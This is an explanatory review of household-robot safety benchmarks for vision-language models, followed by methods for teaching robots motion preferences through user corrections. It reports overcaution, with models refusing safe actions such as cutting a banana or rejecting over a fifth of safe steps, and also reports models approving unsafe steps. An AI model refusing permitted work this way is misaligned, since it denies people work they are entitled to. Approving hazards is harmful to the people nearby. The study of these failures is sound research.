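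A sensible rule can lead to a wrong decision. In a live demonstration, the model, using a camera view of a table, correctly allowed a knife to cut a banana but not a hand. In another attempt, it forbade cutting the banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

### The same room with a different instruction

If a model can often ignore the picture and still score well, a better test has to make that impossible. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving the model the same picture twice with different instructions. One picture shows a living room with a scented candle, a lighter, a coffee table and a window with curtains. Lighting the candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could set fire to the curtains. Neither instruction sounds dangerous and the room doesn't look dangerous, so the model has to consider the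 instruction and the picture together to recognize the risk.

The benchmark has 1,512 such pairs in 14 categories of household hazard, drawn from four standards on machinery, fire, food hygiene and chemicals. For each hazard, a language model described an ordinary scene in which it could occur, and an image generator drew it. Trained experts scored the severity and likelihood of the harm, each from 1 to 5, and Lu and colleagues kept a hazardous instruction only if the product of the two scores was at least 9.

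The benchmark tested 16 VLMs on pairs of instructions, one safe and one unsafe, and counted a pair as correct only if the model approved the safe instruction and rejected the unsafe one. The averages leave out three Google models because Google models were used to make the benchmark. The other 13 got 24.1 per cent of pairs right on average, about the same as random guessing, but they scored this low because they approved most instructions, not because they guessed. They approved 88.1 per cent of the safe instructions and rejected only 30.1 per cent of the unsafe ones. In 70 per cent of pairs they gave both instructions the same verdict, usually approval. GPT-5.2 got 15.7 per cent of pairs right, Claude Opus 4.5 got 28.7, and the best of the 13, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, got 38.6.

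These figures probably exaggerate how badly the models would do in a real room. Lu and colleagues repeated the test with 50 real photographs and newly written instructions, and the 16 models together got 49.4 per cent of pairs right, compared with an average of about 27 per cent on the generated pictures. Either the generated pictures make the important details harder to see, or the new instructions were easier. The models still got about half the pairs wrong, so the problem isn't confined to generated pictures.

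To find out where the models went wrong, Lu and colleagues had a language model read the explanations given with the mistaken verdicts. In about four-fifths of the missed hazards, the explanation never mentioned the relevant object, such as the curtains. Across all errors, 93 per cent of the verdicts were consistent with the model's own explanation. So the models seldom described a danger and then approved it, and mostly they didn't connect the instruction with the relevant object. An explanation isn't a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, and Lu and colleagues don't claim to have found the underlying cause.

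Written principles didn't fix this. A small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, got 27.7 per cent of 303 held-out pairs right on its own and 22.4 per cent when it worked from a constitution. After Lu and colleagues trained it on 2,418 examples with a method that directly corrects its safe-or-unsafe verdict, it got 90.8 per cent right. A second small model, Ministral-8B, rose from 10.2 to the same 90.8 per cent. The held-out pairs came from the same production process as the training pairs, so some of the gain could come from familiarity with the benchmark's patterns. Still, these results make it hard to argue that small models can't make the distinction.

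### From judging a step to carrying out a task

Recognizing one unsafe instruction is easier than completing a whole recipe without taking an unsafe step. Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *CAPSafe*. They gave nine language models a written description of every object in a household scene, including whether it was hot, dirty, metal or switched on. The models received no images, so their failures could not be due to errors in vision.

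The models judged whether single actions were safe in 1,000 cases, half of them unsafe, such as wiping a stove burner that might be hot or cold. The best model, Qwen3-32B, was right 92.6 per cent of the time. The models also wrote complete plans for 243 household jobs, and a text simulator carried out the plans and checked every step. The average scene had 96 objects and 12 potential hazards, and the average job took about 22 steps. To microwave a slice of potato, a model might have to take a metal spoon out of the microwave, avoid an expired potato and a dirty plate, and switch off and close everything at the end.

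The table shows how often a plan both finished the job and avoided every hazard. The guidelines are general safety advice in the prompt. In the last column, the prompt also contained examples of safe plans, and the model reviewed its own plan before the simulator ran it.

| Model | Single actions judged correctly | Safe and successful plans, no extra help | With guidelines | With guidelines, examples and review |
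|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 88.2% | 35.8% | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 25.9% | 44.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 25.1% | 43.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.6% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 30.6% |

The model that was best at judging single actions was therefore poor at planning. One reason is that small risks add up over a task. If a model independently avoided each of 12 hazards 95 per cent of the time, it would get through the whole task without an accident only 54 per cent of the time. Another reason is that some models often failed to finish the task. Qwen3-32B completed only about half of its jobs, safely or not. Gemini-3-pro completed 93 per cent even without help, so its problem was safety.

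Written guidelines helped the stronger models a good deal and the weaker ones hardly at all, which suggests a model has to be fairly capable before it can turn general advice into the right action at the right step. However, GPT-5 wrote the guidelines by summarising the hazards in the dataset. A manufacturer writing advice for kitchens it has never seen would not have that advantage, so Gemini's jump from 35.8 to 67.5 per cent is probably close to the best case. Self-review made GPT-5-mini's plans safer, but the model finished so many fewer jobs that it produced fewer plans that were both safe and successful than it had with guidelines and examples alone.

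Some of the remaining "hazards" would not worry every household. The simulator penalises a robot that leaves a cabinet open, and in 62 per cent of the tasks that Gemini finished unsafely, the problem was something left undone at the end. Leaving a burner on is dangerous in any kitchen, but a cook who is about to put the plates away may want the cabinet left open. Farag and colleagues acknowledge that their scenes mostly reflect the habits and layouts of European and North American homes.

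In *SAFERELBENCH*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) returned to images and tested whether the trouble lies in how objects are arranged. For example, a robot should take a vase off a box before moving the box. Each action is harmless on its own, but doing them in the wrong order can break the vase. The team built 248 simulated household tasks in which the danger came from one object being on, inside or near another, and 259 control tasks without such a relation. Seven VLMs chose one action at a time, with a new view of the scene at each step and a prompt that told them to pay special attention to safety.

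When one object rested on another, GPT-5.4 finished 79 per cent of tasks but only 49 per cent safely. In the matching controls, it finished 94 per cent, nearly all safely. When objects were dangerously close together, such as a liquid near electronics, it finished 37 per cent of tasks safely, compared with 99 per cent in the controls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar results.

For objects inside other objects, GPT-5.4 was safe and successful in 34 per cent of tasks but in only 3 per cent of the controls, which contained difficult hazards of their own. Those controls are therefore no use as a baseline, but the results for the other two groups support Yang and colleagues' view that spatial relations cause the failures. Specific safety tips for each scenario made some models safer, but sometimes also made them finish fewer tasks. The simulated homes had no people in them, so the tests don't include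 the child at the counter.

### What the robot's own body can do

A robot also has to know its own limits, which its manufacturer can write down without knowing anything about the site. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) covers these limits in ASIMOV-2.0, the successor to the original benchmark. In one part, the prompt states a limit, such as 10 kilograms per arm, and the model has to point to the objects in a picture that the robot can safely lift. For another picture, the model has to find a safe place to grip an object that would otherwise tip out of a simple clamp. This comes closer to handling than anything in the other benchmarks.

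The models of September 2025 also did worst on this part. Across 164 combinations of picture and limit, they pointed to something that violated the limit in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. The other two parts of the benchmark consist of 319 written scenarios and 287 short generated videos, both based on hospital injury reports. Given a written scenario, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the most likely injury 92.3 per cent of the time on average. They were less good at judging whether an action would remove, reduce or increase the risk, and the top score was 74 per cent. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 points lower on video than on text and Claude's was 27 points lower, while Gemini's fell only modestly.

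When the video models were asked to identify the moment when a robot could still have prevented the injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second of the human answer in 56 per cent of videos. Even a half-second error could matter if a child is reaching for a pan. Jindal and colleagues also found that the smaller, faster versions of the models generally did worse, which is a problem because a robot often needs a model that can run on board and respond immediately. More time to reason and further training on worked examples of these limits both improved the models' scores.

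Google DeepMind has since added a test, ASIMOV-Agentic, of whether a robot turns to people at the right time. Many of its robots use one model to reason about the task and a VLA to move the arm, and the test covers the reasoning model. According to Google DeepMind's (2026) release post for Gemini Robotics 2, published on 30 July, it measures whether that model refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks, and asks for human intervention when uncertain. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* claims that the new reasoning model beats its predecessor and other leading models on two further tests, one on following safety instructions and one on detecting people nearby. The model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) refers readers to the *Gemini Robotics 2: Safety Technical Report* for the agentic results.

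These are a developer's claims for its own product, and the company is more cautious elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes the safety framework for the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, warns that stopping when a person comes near is ongoing research and not a guaranteed safety-rated system. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next model on 10 November, and Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that, according to Google, this model too can ask a person for help when necessary. So Google, which has perhaps the most evidence that large models have common sense, also treats asking people as part of safe behaviour.

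### Shared hazards and one household's wishes

All of these benchmarks need a right answer for every question, and their makers mostly got one by keeping the cases on which people agree. Sermanet and colleagues settled doubtful labels by a vote. Jindal and colleagues had five people answer each question about the injury scenarios and threw out those where the answers differed too much. Lu and colleagues discarded milder risks. If their experts had rated a splash of water near a laptop as severity 2 and likelihood 3, the product, 6, would have been too low for the case to stay in the benchmark. Benchmarks built in these ways are good tests of whether a model recognises a fire hazard, but they leave out many of the cases in which two reasonable people would want an object handled differently.

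The tests also treat most movements as a single step. In Yang and colleagues' simulator, one command puts a cup on a tray, so carrying tea over the laptop, over the stove or past the person would count as the same action. Even a score of 100 per cent would not show which route a model would take.

A more detailed benchmark would help with that, but it couldn't supply information that isn't in the scene, such as which route a particular cook prefers. In Hostettler's video study, people split almost evenly over speed, so a model that saw only the videos could have pleased only about half of them, however intelligent it was. It could do better if the prompt stated each person's preference, but somebody would first have to find that out.

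Errors on shared hazards, by contrast, look likely to shrink. Makers of the commercial models have replaced most of the versions in these tests. Two small models went from poor to good on GuardianBench within one round of training, extra reasoning time helped on ASIMOV-2.0, and stronger models made better use of the same written advice on CAPSafe. Progress may be uneven, since GPT-5.2 got fewer of Lu and colleagues' pairs right than the older and smaller Qwen2.5-VL-72B. A correct judgement also doesn't guarantee a good movement, because a VLA may not follow a preference it has been given, and a safe plan can still go wrong while the arm is moving.

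Better models also won't settle how cautious a robot should be. Gemini-3-pro caught 99.2 per cent of the unsafe actions in CAPSafe, but it also rejected 22.7 per cent of the safe ones. GPT-4.1 rejected only 10.4 per cent of the safe actions but missed 21.6 per cent of the unsafe ones. More accurate models would make both kinds of mistake less often, but as long as any remain, someone has to decide which kind is worse. Nursery staff would probably put up with a robot that often refuses to move things, while cooks in a busy restaurant kitchen would switch it off.

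## How can a person teach a robot by improving the motions it proposes?

Someone has to tell a robot how cautious to be. Few people could do this in numbers, but a cook can watch the robot carry a knife and move its arm a little farther away. Coactive learning uses this kind of correction. The robot proposes a motion, the person gives back a better one, and the robot adjusts its reward function to fit the correction. The person never has to know or show the best possible motion.

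In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) developed the method for search engines and film recommendations. If a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D and the user clicks on B and D, she would probably have preferred the order B, D, A, C, though that may not be the best order. To check whether clicks are reliable enough for this, they examined records of 16 students who had answered questions with Google, some of whom saw deliberately scrambled results. The order inferred from the clicks was better than the one on the screen for about 60 per cent of queries and worse for about 10 per cent.

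A group at Cornell University then applied the method to robot arms. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) taught Baxter, a two-armed robot, to move groceries across a checkout. Jain, Sharma and Saxena, in *Beyond Geometric Path Planning*, added household jobs on a second robot, the PR2. The 2016 article by Jain and colleagues combines the two papers and adds a full proof. The team chose corrections over demonstrations because each arm has seven joints. To demonstrate a motion properly, a person has to set the posture of the whole arm at every moment, not just the gripper's position, and keep the timing consistent.

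### Propose, improve, update

In each round, the robot samples trajectories for the task, ranks them with its current weights and proposes the top one. The user accepts it or returns an improved version, and the robot then updates its weights. Early proposals can be far from what users want, so users watched them in a simulator before responding.

A planner generates the candidate motions by growing random branches from the starting position until one reaches the goal. On its own, it can return many nearly identical paths, so the team placed imaginary obstacles in the scene to force it to find different ones.

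The easiest way to improve a proposed motion is re-ranking. The user watches the candidate motions on a touch screen in order of their current scores and taps the first one that is better than the top-ranked motion. For a carton of eggs, the user might tap the second motion because it keeps the carton upright and close to the counter.

Re-ranking is useless if every path on the list is bad but the robot already has them in the right order. Baxter's users could then correct the arm itself. When a person takes hold of the robot's wrist, the motors cancel the arm's weight, and the person can easily steer it to a better position. This changes one waypoint, a point that the trajectory passes through, and leaves the rest of the motion to the robot. The team calls it zero-G feedback. It also suits a user who likes the proposed path except for one small error. (Learning from a push while the arm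 keeps moving is a different problem, which other researchers took up later.)

The PR2 has no such mode, so its users dragged the waypoints on a screen, in a 3D program called Rviz.

In the video in Tech Briefs' *Robot Learns Context-Driven User Preferences & How to Safely Handle a Knife*, a man at a checkout corrects the robot Baxter over three rounds without ever giving a complete demonstration. Baxter first passes a knife very close to him, so he moves the arm to keep the knife away. In the next round, he ranks the third trajectory on the screen above the other two. In the last round, he turns the knife, and afterwards Baxter carries it at a distance without pointing it at him.

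### What the weights can express

The robot can only learn preferences that its features can describe. Its score for a trajectory has one part for the objects the arm passes and another for the motion itself. The part for objects uses the yes-or-no properties from the kitchen example, such as hot, liquid and fragile:

s_O = Σ_(j,k) Σ_(p,q) l_k^p · l^q · [w_pq · φ(y_j, o_k)]

Here y_j is a waypoint and o_k an object near it. The factor l_k^p is 1 if the nearby object has property p and 0 if it doesn't, and l^q does the same for the carried object and property q. φ(y_j, o_k) contains the smallest distance between the two objects along each of the three axes, and a fourth number that is 1 if the nearby object is directly below and 0 if it isn't. A waypoint counts only if the nearby object is within a set distance or directly below it. Each of the 36 pairs of properties has its own four weights,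 w_pq, for a total of 144. The pairs are ordered because carrying a full glass past a laptop is different from carrying a laptop past a full glass.

Suppose the cook moves a cup of tea away from her laptop. The tea is hot and liquid, and the laptop is fragile and electronic, so her correction changes the weights of four pairs of properties at once. The robot will now be more careful with cold water near a phone, which she would probably welcome, but also with a hot, dry pan near a glass table, although she has said nothing about heat and glass. The robot needs further corrections with other objects to learn which pairs matter to her.

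Another 75 weights describe the motion. Of these, 27 concern the arm's posture, since a contorted arm may hold a cup safely but be unable to pour from it. Another 28 concern how much the carried object tilts and shakes. To measure shaking, the team split each movement into slow and fast oscillations, which distinguishes a mug that travels smoothly from one that bobs up and down. The last 20 describe the object's distance from the goal and from the surfaces around it. With the six properties in the example list, the robot has 219 weights to learn in total.

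### The update on an invented case

To learn from a correction, the robot adds the features of the improved trajectory to its weights and subtracts those of the trajectory it proposed:

w_new = w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

where y is the proposed trajectory and ȳ is the improved one. The Cornell team calls the algorithm the Trajectory Preference Perceptron, after the perceptron, an early learning algorithm that also corrects its weights after each mistake.

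Suppose a robot carrying a knife past a cook scores each path on two features, its distance from her and its length, both in metres. The weights start at (0, −1), so the robot prefers the shortest path. It proposes one that is 1.0 metres long and passes 0.2 metres from her. She moves the path out to 0.6 metres, which makes it 1.3 metres long. The robot adds the change in the features, (0.4, 0.3), to its weights, which become (0.4, −0.7).

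With these weights, the original path still scores slightly higher than hers (−0.62 against −0.67), so the robot proposes it again. She makes the same correction, which changes the weights to (0.8, −0.4). Her path now scores higher than the original (−0.04 against −0.24).

The robot needed two corrections because, after the first, it still wouldn't accept enough extra path length for the distance gained. The cook added 0.3 metres of path to gain 0.4 metres of distance, or 0.75 metres of path per metre of distance. After one correction, the robot would accept at most 0.57 metres of path per metre of distance (0.4 divided by 0.7). After two, it would accept up to 2 metres.

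That may be more than she wants. Suppose she would accept one extra metre of path for one extra metre of distance, so her true weights are (1, −1). Suppose also that the planner has found a wide detour that is 1.6 metres long and stays 0.8 metres away. After the second correction, this detour scores highest. She has to bring the knife back in, and the same formula moves the weights the other way.

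| Weights | Original path (0.2, 1.0) | Her path (0.6, 1.3) | Wide detour (0.8, 1.6) | Robot proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: (0, −1) | −1.00 | −1.30 | −1.60 | original path |
| After 1 correction: (0.4, −0.7) | −0.62 | −0.67 | −0.80 | original path |
| After 2 corrections: (0.8, −0.4) | −0.24 | −0.04 | 0.00 | wide detour |
| After 3 corrections: (0.6, −0.7) | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.64 | her path |

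The robot hasn't found her true weights, but it ends up with a rate of about 0.86, and any rate between 0.75 and 1.5 leads it to pick her path from these three. It could still pick the wrong path from a different set, and then she would have to correct it again.

The real system differs in its starting point. An untrained robot begins with all its weights at zero, so its first proposal is arbitrary.

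### What the guarantee promises

The method also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Regret is the difference, on the user's own hidden scoring function, between the best trajectory and the one the robot proposed. Jain and colleagues prove that the average regret over T rounds obeys

REG_T ≤ 2C‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (1 / (αT)) Σ ξ_t

C is the greatest possible length of the feature vector, and ‖w*‖ is the length of the user's true weight vector. α measures how helpful the corrections are, as the fraction of the gap between the proposal and the best trajectory that a correction closes. If α = 1, the user always returns the best trajectory. The slack, ξ_t, is the amount by which the correction in round t falls short of that fraction. The robot doesn't need the values of α or ξ.

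If the slack is zero, the bound on the average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. If corrections are half as helpful, the bound doubles. A weaker version of the result requires corrections to be good enough only on average, so the user can occasionally give a poor one. A user who keeps making the same kind of mistake is a bigger problem, because the slack term then never shrinks.

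The proof has four steps.

1. Each update adds the difference between the improved and the proposed features. The product w* · w after T rounds therefore equals the total improvement that the user has made, on her own scale.
2. The weights can't grow very fast. The robot proposed the trajectory that scored highest under its current weights, so the user's trajectory scored no higher. It follows that one update adds at most 4C² to the squared length of w, and after T rounds the length is at most 2C√T.
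3. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Together with the first two steps, this limits the total improvement to 2C√T‖w*‖.
4. By the definition of α, the regret in a round is at most the user's improvement plus the slack, divided by α. Adding up the rounds and dividing by T gives the bound.

In the fourth step, equation 14 of the 2016 article has a minus sign before the slack where it should have a plus. The theorem is correct and agrees with the original result by Shivaswamy and Joachims.

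The guarantee is weak in practice for a robot in a kitchen. For the three knife paths, C is about 1.79 and ‖w*‖ about 1.41. The cook returned the best path each time, so α is 1 and the slack is zero. A robot that starts with zero weights then has an average regret of at most 5.06/√T. But even the worst of the three paths is only 0.1 points below the best on the cook's scale, so the bound adds no information until she has gone through 2,560 rounds. In the worked case, three corrections were enough. The theorem shows that the robot will eventually learn, but experiments are needed to find out whether it learns quickly enough for people to put up with it.

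Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no other algorithm can guarantee a faster rate in general. Their proof uses a case in which every round depends on a new feature, so earlier corrections don't help. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) later derived coactive learning from a more general scheme for learning from corrections and found the same worst-case rate.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that may not hold at a real site. The user's preferences must be a weighted sum of the robot's features, with weights that don't change. The robot must also know what the objects are, and the Cornell team gave it complete knowledge of its surroundings, including every object's properties. A robot that mistook a full cup for an empty one would adjust the wrong weights. Jain and colleagues leave uncertainty about objects to future work and note that it would change the guarantee.

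The second step of the proof is also less secure when people correct the motion by hand. In re-ranking, the user picks from a list that the robot has already sorted by score, so the proposal had the highest score. But someone who moves the arm may create a path that the planner never sampled and already scores higher than the proposal. The proof doesn't cover such a round, although the update may still help.

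### Tests on 51 tasks

The Cornell team tested the method on 35 household tasks with the PR2 and 16 checkout tasks with Baxter. In some tasks, the object itself mattered most, as in pouring water or moving a flower vase. Others involved nearby objects, such as a laptop next to a bowl of water, or nearby people, such as someone standing next to a knife or a hot cup of coffee. Experts rated 2,100 household and 1,300 checkout trajectories from 1 to 5. The team used these ratings only to measure how well the robot ranked the trajectories and did not give them to the robot.

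The main measure, nDCG@1, is the expert rating of the robot's top choice divided by the rating of the best trajectory available. If the best trajectory is rated 5 and the robot's top choice is rated 4, the score is 0.8. The table gives averages over 20 rounds of feedback for robots that started each task from scratch.

| Method | Checkout, all tasks | Checkout, people nearby | Household, all tasks | Household, people nearby |
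|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that only avoids collisions | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Hand-coded preferences | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Learner that treats every correction as ideal | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Coactive learning | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

At the checkout, hand-coded preferences helped somewhat when the risk came from other objects, scoring 0.77, but with people nearby they were hardly better than no preferences at all. However, the team that wrote these rules was also promoting the alternative, and more careful rules might have closed part of the gap.

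The learner in the third row received the same feedback as the coactive one but failed because it treated each correction as a demonstration of the best path. If a user moves a knife ten centimetres away and then another ten, this learner records two different best paths for the same task, and such contradictions accumulate. It seems better to use a correction as a sign of which direction to move in than as a target to match. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (2014) reports a similar result outside robotics. On a noisy dataset, the plain perceptron did best, while algorithms that fully corrected the latest error did relatively poorly.

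It is less clear how much the 144 property weights contributed. In the checkout tests, Jain and colleagues also trained the robot on one group of features at a time. It scored 0.76 with the property pairs alone, 0.86 with the features for the carried object's tilt and shaking, and 0.89 with all the features. So a robot that learned only to carry things level and smoothly did nearly as well as the full system. But these tests may understate the value of the property pairs, because the robots learned each task from scratch. The pairs are mainly meant to help a robot apply what it learned about one object, such as a laptop, to another, such as a phone.

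To test whether earlier teaching helps with a new task, the team first trained robots on similar tasks, then changed the object (from eggs to tomatoes, for example), the surroundings, or both. In all three cases, the trained robots initially ranked trajectories better than untrained ones. Tasks where both had changed were the hardest. The untrained robots caught up with more feedback, so earlier teaching saved the user some corrections but didn't lead to better handling in the end.

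The robot also learned faster from better corrections. It did well when users picked the best of its top five trajectories or tapped the first one that beat its top choice. It improved much more slowly when they could only pick the best of five random trajectories, because those choices have a lower α in the bound.

For a robot at a new site, the most relevant comparison is between the coactive learner and a system trained on a large set of expert ratings from other tasks. The expert-trained system ranked trajectories better before any local feedback, but the coactive learner overtook it after about five corrections on the task at hand. Collecting expert ratings for every kitchen would also be impractical.

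### Seven people and two robots

The ratings in those tests came from experts, so the team also asked seven undergraduates with no connection to the project to train the robots. Five trained Baxter on ten checkout tasks, and two who already knew Rviz trained the PR2 on household tasks. They gave feedback on each task until they were satisfied with the robot's top choice.

Teaching the robot took about five corrections per task, typically three re-rankings and two changes to a waypoint. With Baxter, this took 5.5 minutes on average. The slowest user needed 7.8 minutes, partly because they had the strictest preferences and partly because they had early trouble with the system. The team didn't report times for the PR2, because people found it hard to change the arm's posture on a screen. As the tasks got harder, users relied more on moving waypoints, presumably because none of the listed paths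 was good enough. In one household task, the robot first carried a bowl of water over a person and needed six corrections before it went around them.

Five corrections are few for 219 weights, and the results were good but not excellent. The Baxter users stopped when they were satisfied, yet they rated their own results only 3.8 out of 5 on average, and one gave 3.0. Nobody in the study taught a robot by full demonstration, so the study doesn't show that corrections are easier for people, which was the original argument for using corrections.

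The study also offers some evidence on whether people's preferences differ. Each user rated the trajectories that the others had taught as well as their own. Jain and colleagues report an average difference of 0.6 points for Baxter and conclude that preferences varied only marginally. Even this probably overstates the variation, because the 0.6 ignores the direction of the difference.

| Baxter user | Own results | Others' results | Difference |
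|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 4.0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.6 | +0.7 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 3.2 | +1.2 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.7 | −0.7 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | +0.2 |

If preferences were personal and the robot had learned them, people should like their own results better. But two of the five preferred the others' results, and the average signed difference in scores was only 0.24 points. Perhaps these students wanted much the same things, or perhaps user 4 was bad at teaching the robot. Users 4 and 5 also gave low scores to the system trained on expert ratings, and the researchers suspect that the expert's taste differed from theirs. It is hard to tell with only five people, so the case for asking each person separately needs better evidence.

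### Cheaper feedback and richer corrections

In *PlanIt*, the Cornell group describes its own method, collecting corrections on a robot, as time-consuming and expensive to use across many environments (Jain, Das and colleagues, 2014). The group instead put short videos of a simulated robot on the web, and visitors marked parts of each video as good, neutral or bad. The collection covered 2,500 trajectories in 122 bedrooms and living rooms where people were watching television, talking or working. In most of the trajectories, the robot drove through the room without handling anything.

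The new system misjudged which of two trajectories people preferred in 27 to 32 per cent of cases in bedrooms and 17 to 19 per cent in living rooms. The Trajectory Preference Perceptron was wrong in 33 per cent of cases in bedrooms and 34 per cent in living rooms. A hand-designed rule that counted how often the robot interfered with somebody's activity was wrong in 30 and 23 per cent. So a simple rule did at least as well as coactive learning, although the difference in bedrooms is within the margin of error. The perceptron was trained on fewer environments, and its features were made for moving groceries. Those features probably couldn't represent the space between a viewer and a television, whereas the hand-designed rule was made to measure interference. Having the right features may matter more than whether a person or an algorithm sets the weights.

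Jain and colleagues also tried their web system on a robot holding a knife. The system learned that people want the blade to point away from them and, above all, to stay far from their faces. Strangers on the web can easily supply this kind of preference because nearly everyone shares it.

In *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023) took the opposite approach and asked the user for more in each correction. They argue that the Cornell system needs more rounds because it samples trajectories at random. Their robot instead computes the best path for its current weights, and the user responds by guiding the arm through the whole motion. The robot then updates its weights almost as the Cornell system does, but it multiplies the difference in features by a learning rate between 0 and 1, so a single demonstration changes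 the weights less. The robot learns only four kinds of preference: height above the table, distance from an obstacle, which side of it to pass, and speed.

In Avaei and colleagues' user study, participants chose their own preferences, whereas in several earlier studies the experimenters told participants what to teach. The researchers report that non-experts succeeded within a few rounds, which suggests that full demonstrations aren't too hard for ordinary users, at least when the task is to move one object past one obstacle. But they also let people teach the path and the speed separately, because it is difficult to get the timing right throughout a demonstration. The Cornell team had objected to demonstrations partly for this reason ten years earlier.

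Other researchers have used the same feedback loop for different tasks or with different forms of feedback. In *Coaching a Robotic Sonographer* (2024), an expert corrects the path of a robot that performs ultrasound scans, and the robot learns reward weights under which the corrected path scores higher than the original. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), people improve a poor trajectory by typing up to ten comparisons in conversational language. Researchers also still use rankings of proposed trajectories. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) argues that such methods can produce good results while the teaching remains unintuitive, which makes people's feedback noisier and slows the robot's learning.

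## What can a robot learn from a push, a comparison or a sentence?

The Cornell robots learned only between motions. A cook who sees a robot moving a full cup toward her laptop can't wait for the next motion, so she will push the arm away or shout. Later, she may be willing to say which of two motions she liked better. Each reaction is evidence of what she wants, but each leaves out something different.

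### Pushing the arm while it moves

The most common way to make an arm safe to touch is impedance control, in which the arm behaves as if a spring tied it to its planned path. A person can pull it aside, but it returns as soon as she lets go, so the cook would have to hold the cup away from the laptop until the arm had passed. In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that the robot learn from the push. People usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the robot should change its reward function and replan the rest of the motion.

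Whenever the robot feels a push, it goes through four steps.

1. It measures the push, u, as forces on its joints.
2. It estimates the trajectory that the person wants, ȳ = y + μA⁻¹u. Here y is the planned trajectory, A spreads the push smoothly along the path, and μ sets how far a given force bends it.
3. It updates its weights: w_new = w + α[φ(ȳ) − φ(y)], where φ adds up the features along a trajectory and α is the step size.
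4. It plans the rest of the motion with the new weights.

The third step is the coactive update with a step size. Bajcsy and colleagues derived it from a model of a person who tends to push in ways that increase her reward minus a penalty for her effort. An exact solution would track the probability of every possible set of weights, which is too slow for a moving arm, so the robot keeps only the most likely set. In simulations reported in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) found a negligible difference between this faster method and a more complete calculation done offline.

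Changing the weights also affects parts of the task that the arm hasn't reached yet. If someone pushes the arm closer to one table, it will move closer to the next table too.

In the second step, the robot has to guess how much of the path the person wanted to change, because a push lasts only a moment. The formula also treats force as a measure of how strong the preference is, so a startled user who shoves the arm teaches a stronger preference than a calm one who nudges it, even if both want the same distance from the laptop.

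Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a seven-joint JACO2 arm in three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it closer to the table, and keeping away from a laptop. The robot started each task with the wrong weights, and participants had to correct it during a motion that lasted about 15 seconds. In all three tasks, people used significantly less effort and spent less time touching the robot when it learned from their corrections than when it only yielded and sprang back.

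However, the researchers chose the right behaviour themselves and showed it to the participants, because they had no way to measure what each person wanted. The study therefore shows that people can convey a given preference by pushing, but not that the robot would have learned their own preferences. Avaei and colleagues also point out that the method can't learn how fast people want the arm to move as well as where.

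### A push that changes too much

People can't easily change just one feature when they push an arm with seven joints. Suppose the robot carries a mug too high, and the cook pushes the arm down so that the mug won't break if it falls, but the mug tilts as she pushes. If height and tilt are both measured from 0 to 1, her push might lower the average height from 0.6 to 0.3 and raise the average tilt from 0 to 0.2.

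| | Weight on height | Weight on tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 0 | −0.5 |
| After updating both features | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| After updating height only | −0.3 | −0.5 |

With α = 1, the ordinary update correctly teaches the robot to carry the mug lower, but also cuts the penalty for tilting by two-fifths. She will probably have to push again when the coffee is about to spill, and that push may disturb something else. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning.

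*Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), a news post from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, announced the group's solution, described in the paper *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*. The robot works out which single feature best matches the push and updates only that feature's weight. In the example, that feature is height, so the penalty for tilting doesn't change. Losey and colleagues compared the two rules in a second user study with the JACO2 arm, and concluded that updating only one weight makes learning more efficient by reducing unintended learning.

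The restriction also has a drawback. A cook who wants the mug both lower and farther from the laptop may push it diagonally, and the robot will learn only one of the two. She can then push again to teach the other. The restriction still seems worthwhile, because a missing lesson is easier to notice than a change to something the robot was already doing well.

Bajcsy and colleagues also assume that pushes are independent of one another, given the person's true weights. But someone who lifts the cup over a bowl and then lowers it is making a single correction in two parts. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), the robot instead considers how successive pushes are connected.

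### What the moment of the push adds

The cook may have watched the arm for several seconds before she stepped in. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026) tested whether a robot can learn from both that interval and the correction. The data came from an earlier experiment in which 120 people supervised a seven-joint Kinova arm as it picked up and placed objects. They could pause the arm and show it a better way to continue. Wang used 876 of their corrections, leaving out those made in the last tenth of a motion.

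Each correction yields two sets of comparisons. The first compares the corrected path with the path it replaced. Wang divides both into 30 matching points and assumes that the corrected path is better at every point. The second uses the timing of the correction. Wang assumes that the person saw the motion getting steadily worse until they intervened, so each moment before the correction was better than the next. A neural network then learns a value for each moment that fits these comparisons.

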